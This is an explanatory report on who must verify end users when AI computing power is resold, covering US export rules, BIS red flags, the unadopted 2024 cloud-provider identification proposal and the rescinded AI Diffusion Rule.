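# Who must verify the end user when computing power is resold: the duties of suppliers, cloud providers and customers

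## How computing power is resold, and what a seller must check by default

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors working together for weeks or months, and many companies rent these processors over a network instead of buying them. A company in one country can pay by the hour or by the year to use chips located in a second country and owned by a firm from a third. It is paying for computing power, meaning the calculations the chips carry out.

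Governments care about this trade because the United States restricts who may obtain the most advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has expanded the restrictions in stages since October 2022. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the aim is to limit the computing power that companies headquartered in China can put into frontier AI models. But BIS wrote most of the controls for hardware that crosses a border, and renting computing power does not move the hardware. By the mid-2020s, according to National Law Review (2026), companies from China could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them elsewhere, while Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers. Stopping such rentals requires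 someone to find out who is renting, but export law has mostly placed responsibility on chip sellers, who are usually several contracts removed from the renters.

### The resale chain

In a hypothetical but ordinary sale, the American company Nvidia sells 800 H100s, a data center chip it introduced in 2022, to a server company in Taiwan. The server company mounts eight chips in each machine, which gives it 100 servers to sell. Both firms are suppliers, meaning companies that sell advanced chips or servers containing them, including distributors. Nvidia knows the server company, but it learns about the next buyer only through that company unless it makes its own inquiries.

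The server company sells all 100 machines to a data center operator in Japan, which will hold the chips and make their computing power available. At the time of sale, the seller can see the buyer's corporate name, the site, the power supply, who pays, and often the inside of the building, because the seller's engineers install the racks. It cannot see who will log in, and many of those people are not yet customers.

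The operator in this example is also a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power over a network. Some other cloud providers own no building and lease capacity in someone else's. The operator has accounts, invoices, the network addresses people connect from, and a record of how many chips each account occupies and for how long. It can see that one account kept 400 chips busy for six weeks, which looks like the training of a model, but it ordinarily cannot tell who the model is for. If the account belongs to a reseller, a company that buys computing power from a cloud provider and rents it to others, the operator's records may list one name for dozens of users.

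The reseller, in Singapore, deals directly with the customer. It knows the customer's name, billing address and whatever the customer chose to tell it about the project. The customer is a small AI company whose engineers run the jobs, so it is the end user in the plain sense of the person or company that uses the chips or their computing power. But the customer may be training the model for a client in Shenzhen, and that client may be named only in the customer's own contract.

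That last link matters legally because the BIS interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19 (the November 2026 rule), covers computing power supplied "to or for" certain foreign companies. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight reports that BIS includes cases where a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted company or provides models to it.

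Contracts could help pass the missing information back up the supply chain, but many were not written for that purpose. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing offtake contracts, under which customers commit to take capacity, may not give suppliers and operators what they need. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that data center owners prohibit restricted use and resale by contract and reserve the right to audit, suspend and terminate. Even with a good contract, Nvidia or the server company can refuse the entire sale only before delivery, and without seeing who the users are. The reseller can see the users but can only close their accounts, which means losing revenue.

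### Notifying, asking and verifying

Governments can require three different things of a seller in this chain, and public argument about "know your customer" rules often runs them together.

A duty to notify requires a seller only to tell the buyer or the government something, as a shop does when it posts a sign saying that it sells no beer to anyone under 18. A duty to ask requires the seller to collect statements or certificates from the buyer, but not to test them. A wine website does this when it asks visitors to tick a box if they are adults. A duty to verify requires the seller to check who the customer, its owners or its users are, and to act on the result. A bartender who checks an identity card but still serves a 17-year-old has not met this duty.

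A duty to ask and a duty to verify differ in who is responsible when a customer lies. If a 16-year-old ticks a wine merchant's box to confirm they are old enough, the merchant has still met a duty to ask. If the same 16-year-old drinks at a bar with a duty to verify, the bar must explain why it served them. The term "know-your-customer checks" means procedures for establishing who a customer is and who owns or controls it. It doesn't show which duty applies, because a seller who has customers fill in a form and never checks the answers has only asked.

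One sale can involve all three duties at different points in the resale chain. The law firm Jones Day writes in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) that the November 2026 rule requires suppliers to notify recipients that certain later uses need a license and to ask whether a data center's customers are restricted companies, and that BIS expects data centers to check those customers.

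### What the export rules cover

The controls are in the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. They also apply to many items that never enter the United States. Under Part 734, BIS treats an advanced chip made abroad as subject to the regulations if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the plant that made it is itself such a product. For the most advanced chips, this applies whatever their destination, so the regulations can cover a sale between a Taiwanese and a Japanese company.

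An export is usually a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as moving the 100 servers from Taiwan to Japan. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. Selling 20 servers to a firm across town is an in-country transfer, and changing only what the servers are used for can be one too, even if they stay in their racks under the same owner. BIS counts a shipment in transit through a third country as an export to its final destination, so an indirect route does not avoid the rules for that destination.

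Renting is harder to classify. BIS long held that renting out computing power is not an export, since nothing is shipped to the renter. The definition of "end-user" also suggests that renters are not covered. New Mexico Consortium's *Export Control Definitions* reproduces that definition, under which the end user is the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, and may be the purchaser but not a forwarding agent or other intermediary. Someone who rents time on a chip uses it without receiving it. Under that wording, the end user of the 800 chips is most naturally the operator in Japan, not the engineers in Singapore.

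A license is permission from BIS for an export, reexport or other regulated activity. A seller may need one because of what the item is and where it is going, or because of who will use it or for what, whatever the destination. A requirement based on the use is called an end-use control. BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) contains an older example, restrictions on microprocessors for military end uses. A seller's state of mind matters most for end-use controls, because many of them apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. Sellers can look up whether a chip needs a license for China, but not what a buyer will do with it.

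To decide which chips are advanced enough to control, BIS relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much calculation a chip can do. National Law Review gives the formula as twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length of the operation:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. It counts as two operations, which is why the formula has a factor of 2. The formula also multiplies by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number, so that more precise arithmetic scores higher. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. A chip that performed half as many per second on 16-bit numbers would have the same TPP.

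The combined TPP of a group of chips is its "aggregate TPP". For the 800 H100s it is 12,665,600, slightly more than the 12,000,000 at which the November 2026 rule's limit on supplying restricted companies begins. The measure depends on performance rather than chip count, so 352 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at roughly 36,000 each, come to about the same total.

### The headquarters test

A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The regulations group the embargoed countries as "Country Group D:5". Katten lists 24 of them, including Russia, Iran, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Morrison Foerster notes that China includes Hong Kong for export control purposes.

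So the small AI company in Singapore is restricted if a group in Shenzhen owns it, even if every employee works in Singapore and every server is in Japan. An independent company whose founders moved its headquarters from Shenzhen to Singapore would seem to pass. BIS has tried to close off that route with the November 2026 rule, which focuses on direct and indirect ownership or control. Holland & Knight thinks the wording appears to extend "ultimate parent" to cover control as well as ownership.

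A seller can't settle either half of the test from the address on an order form. A company register may show that the buyer belongs to a holding company in a third country, which in turn belongs to another holding company. Where an owner's influence comes through loans, board seats or family ties, there may be no document that settles the question. How far a seller must investigate depends on what the law presumes it to know.

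### Knowledge, red flags and the default rule

BIS's *Part 772*, as it stood in August 2026, defines knowledge more broadly than everyday speech does. It includes awareness of "a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about. An investigator may infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning them. The same definition covers "reason to know" and "reason to believe". A server company that thinks its buyer will very likely pass the machines to a forbidden user therefore has knowledge, even if nobody ever admitted the plan. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), called BIS's growing emphasis on this full definition the most important trend in enforcement.

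BIS has long been lenient about what a seller must check. Its "know your customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, dates from 1996. Under the text as it stood at the start of 2026, exporters have "no affirmative duty" to inquire, verify or "go behind" the customer's representations unless there are warning signs ("red flags") or the regulations expressly require it. Otherwise, a seller may rely on what the customer states and repeat it in its own export documents. For license applications, the regulations demand documentary evidence.

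A server company has a duty not to avoid learning the truth about a sale. BIS calls such avoidance self-blinding, and gives the example of a company that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the actual end use. Such a policy does not protect the company from liability and usually makes the penalty worse. Managers cannot rely on their own ignorance either, because BIS can attribute to the firm what any employee knows. If the engineer who installs the racks in Japan hears that the whole hall is for a company in Shenzhen, the server company may be treated as knowing this even if he tells no one.

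A red flag is a circumstance that suggests a forbidden use or user. A seller normally has no duty to inquire, but when a red flag appears it must ask about it, weigh the answers, and go ahead only if they explain it. If doubt remains, the seller should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a license application. A seller that proceeds with the flag unexplained risks BIS treating it as having had knowledge all along.

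Many of BIS's 29 listed red flags concern shipments of physical goods, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer declining routine installation, or a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. Red flag 21 applies much more closely to the resale chain. It covers orders in which the ultimate owner or user is uncertain, such as chipmaking equipment bound for a distributor that manufactures nothing, and BIS singles out advanced computing items as goods whose users a seller would typically know. The flag fits a server broker well but the operator in Japan poorly, because the operator will install and run the machines itself, and its order looks complete even if it doesn't mention who rents them.

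Red flag 29 would impose a duty to verify on a seller that knows a foreign party has an owner on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations that face special license requirements. The seller would have to determine the percentage of ownership or, if it could not, obtain any license that the owner's listing would require. BIS suspended the flag in November 2025, along with the rest of the rule that introduced it, and has extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

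BIS wrote the guidance for people who export, reexport or transfer things. A reseller that neither owns nor ships chips does not clearly fall into any of these groups, so the default rule has done little to make the seller who deals directly with the customer investigate. Only red flag 28, added in January 2025, directly addresses companies that rent out computing power. Under it, a provider helping to train certain powerful models for a customer headquartered outside a list of favoured countries should ask whether the customer intends to export the model. If so, the provider should apply for any license needed or tell the customer that it must apply. The flag depended on a control over the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule removed that control.

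## The 2024 proposal on US cloud providers and their foreign resellers

On January 29, 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers to verify their customers and make the providers responsible for the foreign companies that resell their services. The rule never took effect, but it describes in detail how a government might extend customer checks through a chain of resellers.

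### Two executive orders

The plan began as a measure against hackers. In Executive Order 13984 of January 19, 2021, President Trump told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which contains the proposal, explains that foreign hackers rent American servers to steal data or spy, then move to other servers before investigators can identify them. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are, so a court order served on the American provider may reveal little.

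The Department of Commerce received 21 comments on *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), its advance notice seeking advice on how to carry out the order. Before the department published a draft, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. He called for a report to the government whenever a foreign person used an American cloud provider to train a large AI model that could help with hacking. He also wanted providers to ensure that their foreign resellers verified customers. The 2024 proposal was meant to carry out both orders.

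The proposal aimed to end anonymity, so it did not bar anyone from renting because of nationality. A company in Shenzhen that gave its true name, owners and address could have opened an account. The Secretary could ban or restrict accounts through a "special measure", but only after finding reasonable grounds to think that a particular person or country was linked to hacking through American cloud services. BIS relied on the president's emergency economic powers instead of the Export Administration Regulations, so it did not have to decide whether renting out computing power is an export. Congress took up that question in the Remote Access Security Act.

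### Who counted as a provider or a reseller

The proposal covered "Infrastructure as a Service". *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which reproduces the text in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, defines this as processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. The definition has no minimum size, so a student in Brazil renting one small server would have been a foreign customer, as would a foreign laboratory renting 10,000 H100s. Free trials would have counted too.

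The duties fell on any US person offering such a service, including American resellers and the foreign branches of American companies. BIS left out foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies under local law, after commenters argued that including them would go beyond order 13984. The rule also would not have covered the Japanese operator in the earlier example or anyone who rented from it.

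The proposal used the term "foreign reseller" for a foreign person who opens an account to supply cloud services to someone else. If an American company had owned the 800 H100s, the Singapore company renting them on to others would have been its foreign reseller.

### Checking customers and their owners

Each provider would have needed a written "customer identification program" and would first have had to determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, the rule would not have applied to the account. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. A company registered in Delaware would therefore still have faced the checks if a foreign individual living abroad owned a quarter of it.

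The provider would have to collect the names, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, and means and source of payment of foreign customers and owners. It would also have to record where the customer would use the service and the IP addresses from which the customer reached the account, with dates and times. A company would have to state where it was legally organised and name its beneficial owners. BIS decided against requiring national identity numbers because public comments had persuaded it that checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

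The proposal required the provider, after asking for a customer's information, to form a reasonable belief that it knew the customer's true identity before opening the account. It could use documents, other evidence or both. Its program had to set out when it would refuse an account, what a customer could do while checks continued, and when it would close an account after they failed. Customers had to report new beneficial owners, and the provider had to recheck its customer information periodically. It had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

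### Answering for a reseller

Under the proposal, an American provider would have to notify the Commerce Department before renting 400 H100s to the reseller in Singapore. The reseller would need its own written identification program, with the same standards for verifying customers and keeping records. Every year the provider would have to collect a certification form for each foreign reseller and send it to the Department. The form would cover, among other things, how many customers the reseller had and how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify.

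The provider had ten calendar days to hand over the reseller's program if the Department asked for it. If evidence showed that the reseller was not running the program, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent hacking, the provider had to take steps to close the reseller's account. It had to end the relationship within 30 calendar days if it knew the reseller had not fixed the problems, or if continuing it would increase the risk of abuse.

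This design would have given the US government influence over a company in Singapore that it could not easily inspect. The Department would have assessed the American provider and penalised it for failures. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison.

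Under the proposal, a US cloud provider would have learned little about its foreign resellers' customers. It would have had to keep a document describing how each reseller checked customers, but the customer records would have stayed with the reseller. The provider would also have had to "ensure" that the reseller complied, but not to test a sample of the reseller's accounts. A reseller with a well-written program could therefore have checked customers carelessly without being noticed until other evidence turned up.

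A longer chain of resellers would have been even harder to control. BIS described a foreign reseller as a company with an account at an American provider. If the Singapore reseller sold capacity to a second reseller in Malaysia, the Singapore company would have had to verify the Malaysian company as its customer, but the proposal did not clearly make anyone responsible for checking the Malaysian company's customers.

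### Reports on training large models

The proposal also required a provider to report a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model with capabilities useful for hacking. The provider had 15 days to report once it had "knowledge" of the transaction, in the sense used in the export rules. A foreign reseller had 15 days to report to the provider, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction.

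The report had to identify the customer and its owners and estimate the number of calculations in the training run. It also had to give the run's expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the measures protecting the model's weights from theft. BIS left the technical threshold for a "large" model to later rules. Order 14110 had set a provisional threshold of more than 10^26 operations and a minimum size for the computing cluster.

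The proposal's examples show who must report and when. In one, an American company trains a model for a foreign company on equipment housed in a third company's building. The American company must report, but the building's owner need not. In another, an investor pays a foreign AI company partly in cloud credits, and must report if it has reason to believe that the company will use them to train such a model. In a third, a training run starts below the threshold and becomes reportable when the engineers change the training procedure.

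These reports would have helped only partly with the small AI company in Singapore that trains a model for a client in Shenzhen. The reseller would have verified the AI company and its owners, but not the client. A large enough training run would still have been reportable, because the AI company is foreign. However, the report would have had to cover only the AI company and its owners, so it could have left out the client.

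A provider that learned a reseller had failed to report would have to ask for written confirmation and evidence that the reseller had complied or corrected the failure. If the reseller still did not comply, the provider would have to suspend service until it received adequate assurances.

### The exemption for preventing abuse

A provider could be exempted from the identification program if it persuaded the Secretary of Commerce that its defenses against abuse were good enough. It would have to run a program to detect red flags, which in this rule meant signs of hacking, and respond to them with steps such as contacting the customer, suspending the account or calling the police. Senior management would have to approve the program, and the provider would have to oversee its resellers effectively. The Secretary would consult other departments and consider whether the provider cooperated with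 law enforcement and with industry efforts to share data. A provider could also seek an exemption covering a single foreign reseller.

The exemption would have replaced identity checks with checks on how customers used their accounts. That makes some sense against hackers, who can pass a document check with a stolen identity but may still be detected by their activity. It would do less to reveal a Chinese company training an ordinary language model, because such a customer pays its bills and doesn't attack anyone. Exempt providers would still have had to report large training runs.

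### How banks check customers

The proposal's design closely follows banking law, down to the phrase "customer identification program". Since 2018, US banks have also had to identify the people behind companies that open accounts. According to *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), these are every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, directly or through other companies, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. In FinCEN's example, Betty owns 20 percent of a customer through one company and 16⅔ percent through another, a total of 36⅔ percent, so the bank must identify her as an owner. It need not identify Carl as one, because he owns only 16⅔ percent.

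The bank must verify that Betty is who she claims to be, for instance from a copy of her passport, but it need not verify that she owns 36⅔ percent of the company. It must ask about ownership, but FinCEN lets it rely on what the customer's representative says unless it knows facts that would reasonably call the information into question. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* also stresses the difference between checking a person's identity and establishing ownership. FinCEN tells companies not to name a stand-in as owner, but a stand-in with a genuine passport could pass the identity check.

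Even an honest answer about ownership may not identify the parent company, which the headquarters test depends on, because banks ask about individuals. Suppose a Shenzhen group with thousands of small shareholders owns the Singapore customer. If no individual holds 25 percent, the bank would record only a senior manager. The 2024 proposal defined owners in much the same way, so a cloud provider might have completed every check without learning of the Shenzhen group.

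In November 2026 the Treasury proposed loosening the rules on how banks collect this information. According to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, banks could obtain owners' details from a third party, such as a data vendor, but the person opening the account would still have to certify that the details were accurate to the best of that person's knowledge. For later updates, a spoken confirmation could be enough if the bank knew of nothing that cast doubt on the original certification, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). Comments are due on January 19, 2027, and the existing rule applies in the meantime.

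The bank could detect a false answer by comparing it with outside data, but the proposal would not require this. The certification adds little protection if the person signing does not know who the real owners are. A cloud provider that copied this method would have better records but would still depend heavily on the customer's word.

Correspondent banking is a closer match for the resale chain. One bank holds an account for a client bank and handles payments for that bank's customers. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, published guidance on this relationship in 2016. Under it, the first bank has to understand the client bank's business, assess its controls, and ask about payments that look unusual, but it is not expected to check each of the client bank's customers.

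When one bank holds an account for another and the client bank's customers can use it directly, the Financial Action Task Force additionally expects the first bank to satisfy itself that the client bank has checked those customers and can supply the information on request. The 2024 proposal would have imposed a roughly similar duty on American cloud providers, since a reseller's customers run their jobs on the provider's machines. But a client bank normally has a license and a supervisor in its own country, while a cloud reseller usually has neither, so the American provider might have been the only outsider looking at the reseller's checks.

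### The objections

Much of the criticism in the 2021 comments concerned cost. BIS responded by letting each provider design a program suited to its size and risks, and by offering the exemption. It estimated that identifying and verifying a customer would take an employee 20 minutes on average, and that total compliance costs would be between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide partly because BIS did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The low figure is based on 25 providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, although BIS thought that most of them would not be affected.

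Neither figure includes what foreign resellers would have spent on their own programs. BIS could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because American providers treat that information as confidential, so it assumed that about half the providers had at least one.

Several commenters wanted the rule to be consistent with European and Californian data protection law. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the information was either not protected or fell under an exemption, but did not say which exemption. The i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, raised privacy again, writing of "grave concerns" about harm to users who value the security of their personal and commercial information. It also thought the rule would damage national security, and it joined other associations in asking the Secretary of Commerce to reconsider.

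In 2021, some other commenters warned that the threat of special measures would push foreign customers toward providers headquartered outside the United States. The proposal would have required the Secretary to weigh any competitive disadvantage before choosing a special measure, but that would not have kept customers who disliked the routine checks. A customer in Singapore could have avoided all of those checks by renting from the Japanese operator.

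Some of the 2021 commenters also doubted that the checks would work, because they thought hackers were savvy enough to get around identity verification. BIS did not answer that point separately. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, supported the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but argued that the proposed solutions would be ineffective.

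Providers cannot normally see a reseller's customers, and this was the hardest practical problem. BIS proposed that resellers check their customers and that providers vouch for those checks. BIS seems to have been unsure how well this would work, because it asked for comments on how hard it would be for providers to collect information from resellers, investigate them and end their contracts. It also asked whether providers already required resellers to verify their customers.

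### What became of the proposal

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, lists no later event. As of December 2026, BIS appears neither to have issued a final rule nor to have formally withdrawn the proposal. The comments have therefore not received the official response that a final rule would contain.

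On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked order 14110, including its instruction to collect reports on AI training and its explicit instruction to make providers answer for their foreign resellers' checks. He left his own order 13984 in place, so the instruction to verify foreign customers remained in force. That order also mentions sub-lessees, which might have supported some duty concerning resellers. The draft regulation names both orders in its statement of purpose, but its list of legal authorities includes order 13984 and not order 14110. BIS could therefore probably have gone ahead with the identification program alone.

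Both orders required the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations, which the January 2024 notice did, but neither required BIS to issue a final rule. When BIS returned to rented computing power in November 2026, it used the Export Administration Regulations and based the new limits on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing power is supplied.

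## Assurances from chip buyers: US rules before November 2026

While the 2024 proposal stalled, BIS was working on the first step in the resale chain, the sale of the chips themselves. Between January 2025 and May 2026, it issued two rules and several guidance documents that called for suppliers to collect promises from buyers before delivery. Most of the promises concerned the hardware, but some concerned the people who would later rent it.

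### Small orders under the AI Diffusion Rule

On January 15, 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required suppliers to get a license to send the most advanced chips to any foreign country, unless one of several exceptions applied.

One exception was for buyers that needed few chips. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) limited each buyer to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year from all suppliers combined, enough for 1,699 H100s. BIS counted deliveries against the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a group could not get a new allowance by ordering through each subsidiary. Buyers located or headquartered in China, Macau or an embargoed country could not use the exception. Suppliers using it could not ship through distributors, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to companies that file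 export data.

Before the shipment, the buyer had to sign a certificate acknowledging that the chips were coming under this exception and agreeing not to export or transfer them to a forbidden use or user. The buyer also certified that it had not yet received its full allowance of 26,900,000 TPP for the year. The supplier had to email a copy of the certificate to BIS within 30 days of shipping. For a shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, about 200 H100s, the supplier also had to notify BIS beforehand. The buyer had to tell BIS when it had used up its allowance.

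The supplier did not have to check any of this, and it could hardly have checked the statement about quantity, because it saw only its own deliveries. By adding up the quantities in the certificates and notices from all suppliers, BIS might have caught a buyer that had told each of them it was under the limit, but this would not have exposed a buyer that hid its parent company.

The certificate also contained nothing about renters. If an operator in Malaysia had bought 1,500 H100s, kept them in its own building and rented them to a company in Shenzhen for ordinary commercial work, it could probably have signed the certificate truthfully, since BIS had long held that renting out computing power is not an export.

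The limit applied to what the buyer had actually received, so an excess shipment would have fallen outside the exception and needed a license even if the buyer had lied about quantity and the supplier had believed the lie. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a supplier that uses any license exception certifies that its conditions are met. A deceived supplier could have pointed to BIS's general guidance, which lets sellers rely on customers' statements when there are no red flags, but the exception itself contained no such protection.

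### Data centers vetted by the government

An operator that wanted more chips could ask BIS to vet it in advance as a "validated end user", and suppliers could then ship to it without a separate license for each sale. This was much more demanding, and most of the burden fell on the operator.

BIS required the operator to be free of ties to military and intelligence users of concern, and to report stakes and debts held by companies headquartered in China, Macau or an embargoed country. Only an operator listed on a stock exchange in a favoured country could leave out investments under 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. The 2024 proposal generally required cloud providers to identify only owners with stakes of 25 percent or more.

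Twice a year the operator had to give BIS a count of its advanced chips at each facility, including any it had lost, damaged, moved or resold. It had to log usage, keep its compliance records for five years and cooperate when BIS audited its records and buildings. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to its cybersecurity every year.

The conditions also barred the operator from renting chips to customers headquartered outside the favoured countries for training the most powerful models, unless BIS gave permission. The operator had to carry out "end user due diligence" continuously and tell BIS if it failed to meet any condition. In effect, it had to verify where its large training customers were headquartered, because it could not have complied otherwise. Customers could still generally rent chips for inference (running a finished model). BIS wrote that it would forbid such rentals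 only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing power in the United States.

An operator that lied about its owners or customers could have lost its status in one country or worldwide, and BIS could have refused it chips and licenses. The conditions did not require suppliers to check the operator's answers. A supplier that shipped to an approved operator in good faith could have said it had relied on BIS's vetting.

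BIS never applied either arrangement. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was abandoning the rule, but it did not remove the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined that announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that the GAO considered the announcement itself a rule that had to be submitted to Congress, and that the AI Diffusion Rule therefore remained legally in effect. BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, and Holland & Knight notes that this also ended the small-order exception and the authorization for vetted data centers.

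### The red flags of May 2025

On the day it announced the rescission, BIS also published guidance for chip sellers, the *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), on when supplying chips for AI training may require a license. For example, a supplier may need a license if it knows that a cloud provider will use the chips to train models for companies headquartered in China or another restricted country, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Training a recommendation system for a Shenzhen company's online shop would not meet that test.

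A data center operator could also need a license if it transferred chips it already held to someone it knew would use them that way. BIS warned foreign companies that it might put them on the Entity List for training such models, even if they had broken no rule.

The companion document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists 11 red flags for sellers of advanced chips. Several describe a company that may exist only to receive a shipment. It might have bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or have almost no presence online. It might also give a home address for far more chips than one person could use, or list a law office or a virtual office as the end user's address.

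Other red flags arise when a supplier cannot establish where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, or when the data center cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for the servers. The last red flag arises when a cloud provider "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China.

This last flag made the renters relevant to the chip sale, but it mentions only the users' own headquarters, not those of their parent companies. A provider could therefore truthfully give the assurance even if its customers included the small AI company in Singapore from the earlier example, which is owned by a Shenzhen group.

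BIS also recommended steps for all three kinds of duty. It said suppliers should tell buyers that the chips are subject to US rules, and ask for an end-user certificate and a written statement from the data center that the end user is authorised to operate there. BIS called it "a best practice" for suppliers to verify such statements by visiting the site or using independent auditors. A visitor could confirm that the servers are in their racks and that the building has enough power, but would need the operator's customer records to learn who rents the servers.

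BIS suggested that cloud providers promise they were not giving restricted companies access to advanced chips for training AI models. This promise did not cover inference, so a provider could sign it while renting chips to a Chinese company that used them to run a chatbot. BIS also suggested that buyers promise to pass the export rules on to their own customers and to others involved in later exports or transfers. It was unclear whether this second promise covered resellers of computing power, because they receive no chips.

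The guidance singled out data centers with at least 10 megawatts of capacity for advanced servers, because they might offer enough chips to train models for companies from countries of concern. An eight-chip H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so 10 megawatts would run about 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips. The Japanese hall in the earlier example, with its 100 servers, would need only about 1 megawatt, yet its computing power is slightly above the limit BIS chose in November 2026. The red flags apply to smaller sites too, but a supplier using the 10-megawatt figure to decide where to look closely would probably have given that hall little attention.

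### Whether the guidance was binding

Much of the document reads as advice. BIS encouraged companies to consider adding its suggestions to their existing procedures, and said it did not intend the suggestions to replace customer certificates already in use. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the documents are not regulations, but concludes that together they set new standards for what companies should know and how far they should investigate. A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* also treats them as less than official rules and expects BIS to scrutinise the sales they describe.

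The guidance still matters, because BIS may treat a supplier that ignores a red flag as having known of the violation. By publishing the list, BIS made it harder for a supplier to argue that it had seen nothing suspicious in, say, a new customer that would not name its parent company. Suppliers did not have to visit data centers, but a supplier that skipped a visit after seeing a red flag took a legal risk.

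If a cloud provider signed the suggested promise and the promise was false, a supplier that believed it and saw no other warning signs would probably not have violated the rules. The license requirement depended on the supplier's knowledge, and the signed promise would be good evidence in its favour. The promise would help much less if the supplier's files also showed that the provider was founded in 2023, had no website and took deliveries at a law office. The provider could face penalties if it had knowingly taken part in a violation, and could be added to the Entity List even if it had not.

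### Chinese companies' units abroad

BIS also created doubt about an older requirement when it set aside the AI Diffusion Rule. Since November 17, 2023, suppliers had needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent there, even if the receiving unit was in another country. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg writes in *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most advanced chips out of its original section. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies could wonder whether they still needed a license to sell H100s to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia.

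The 2023 license requirement remained in force, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on May 31, 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig takes the same view in *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*. The news outlet NTD gives a different picture in *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, reporting that the Trump administration had left Chinese firms a way to get the chips for a year and that nobody knew how many had gone through.

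Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* reports that BIS let data centers keep using and servicing chips they had received without a required license until further notice.

A supplier has to identify the buyer's ultimate parent to apply this requirement, and a false answer is hard to detect. The May 2025 red flags cover a buyer that refuses to name its parent or gives incomplete information, but not one that names the wrong company and backs this up with plausible documents. As with the promises about AI training, a deceived supplier's best defense would be that it had asked, checked what it could and found no warning sign.

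The guidance concerned chips delivered to a Chinese company's foreign unit. The 2023 wording did not expressly cover the same company renting chips from an independent Malaysian operator. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS later took the position that the wording had covered such rentals all along. That would surprise a supplier that had sold to the Malaysian operator believing that only the buyer's own headquarters mattered.

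### Licenses to send H200s to China

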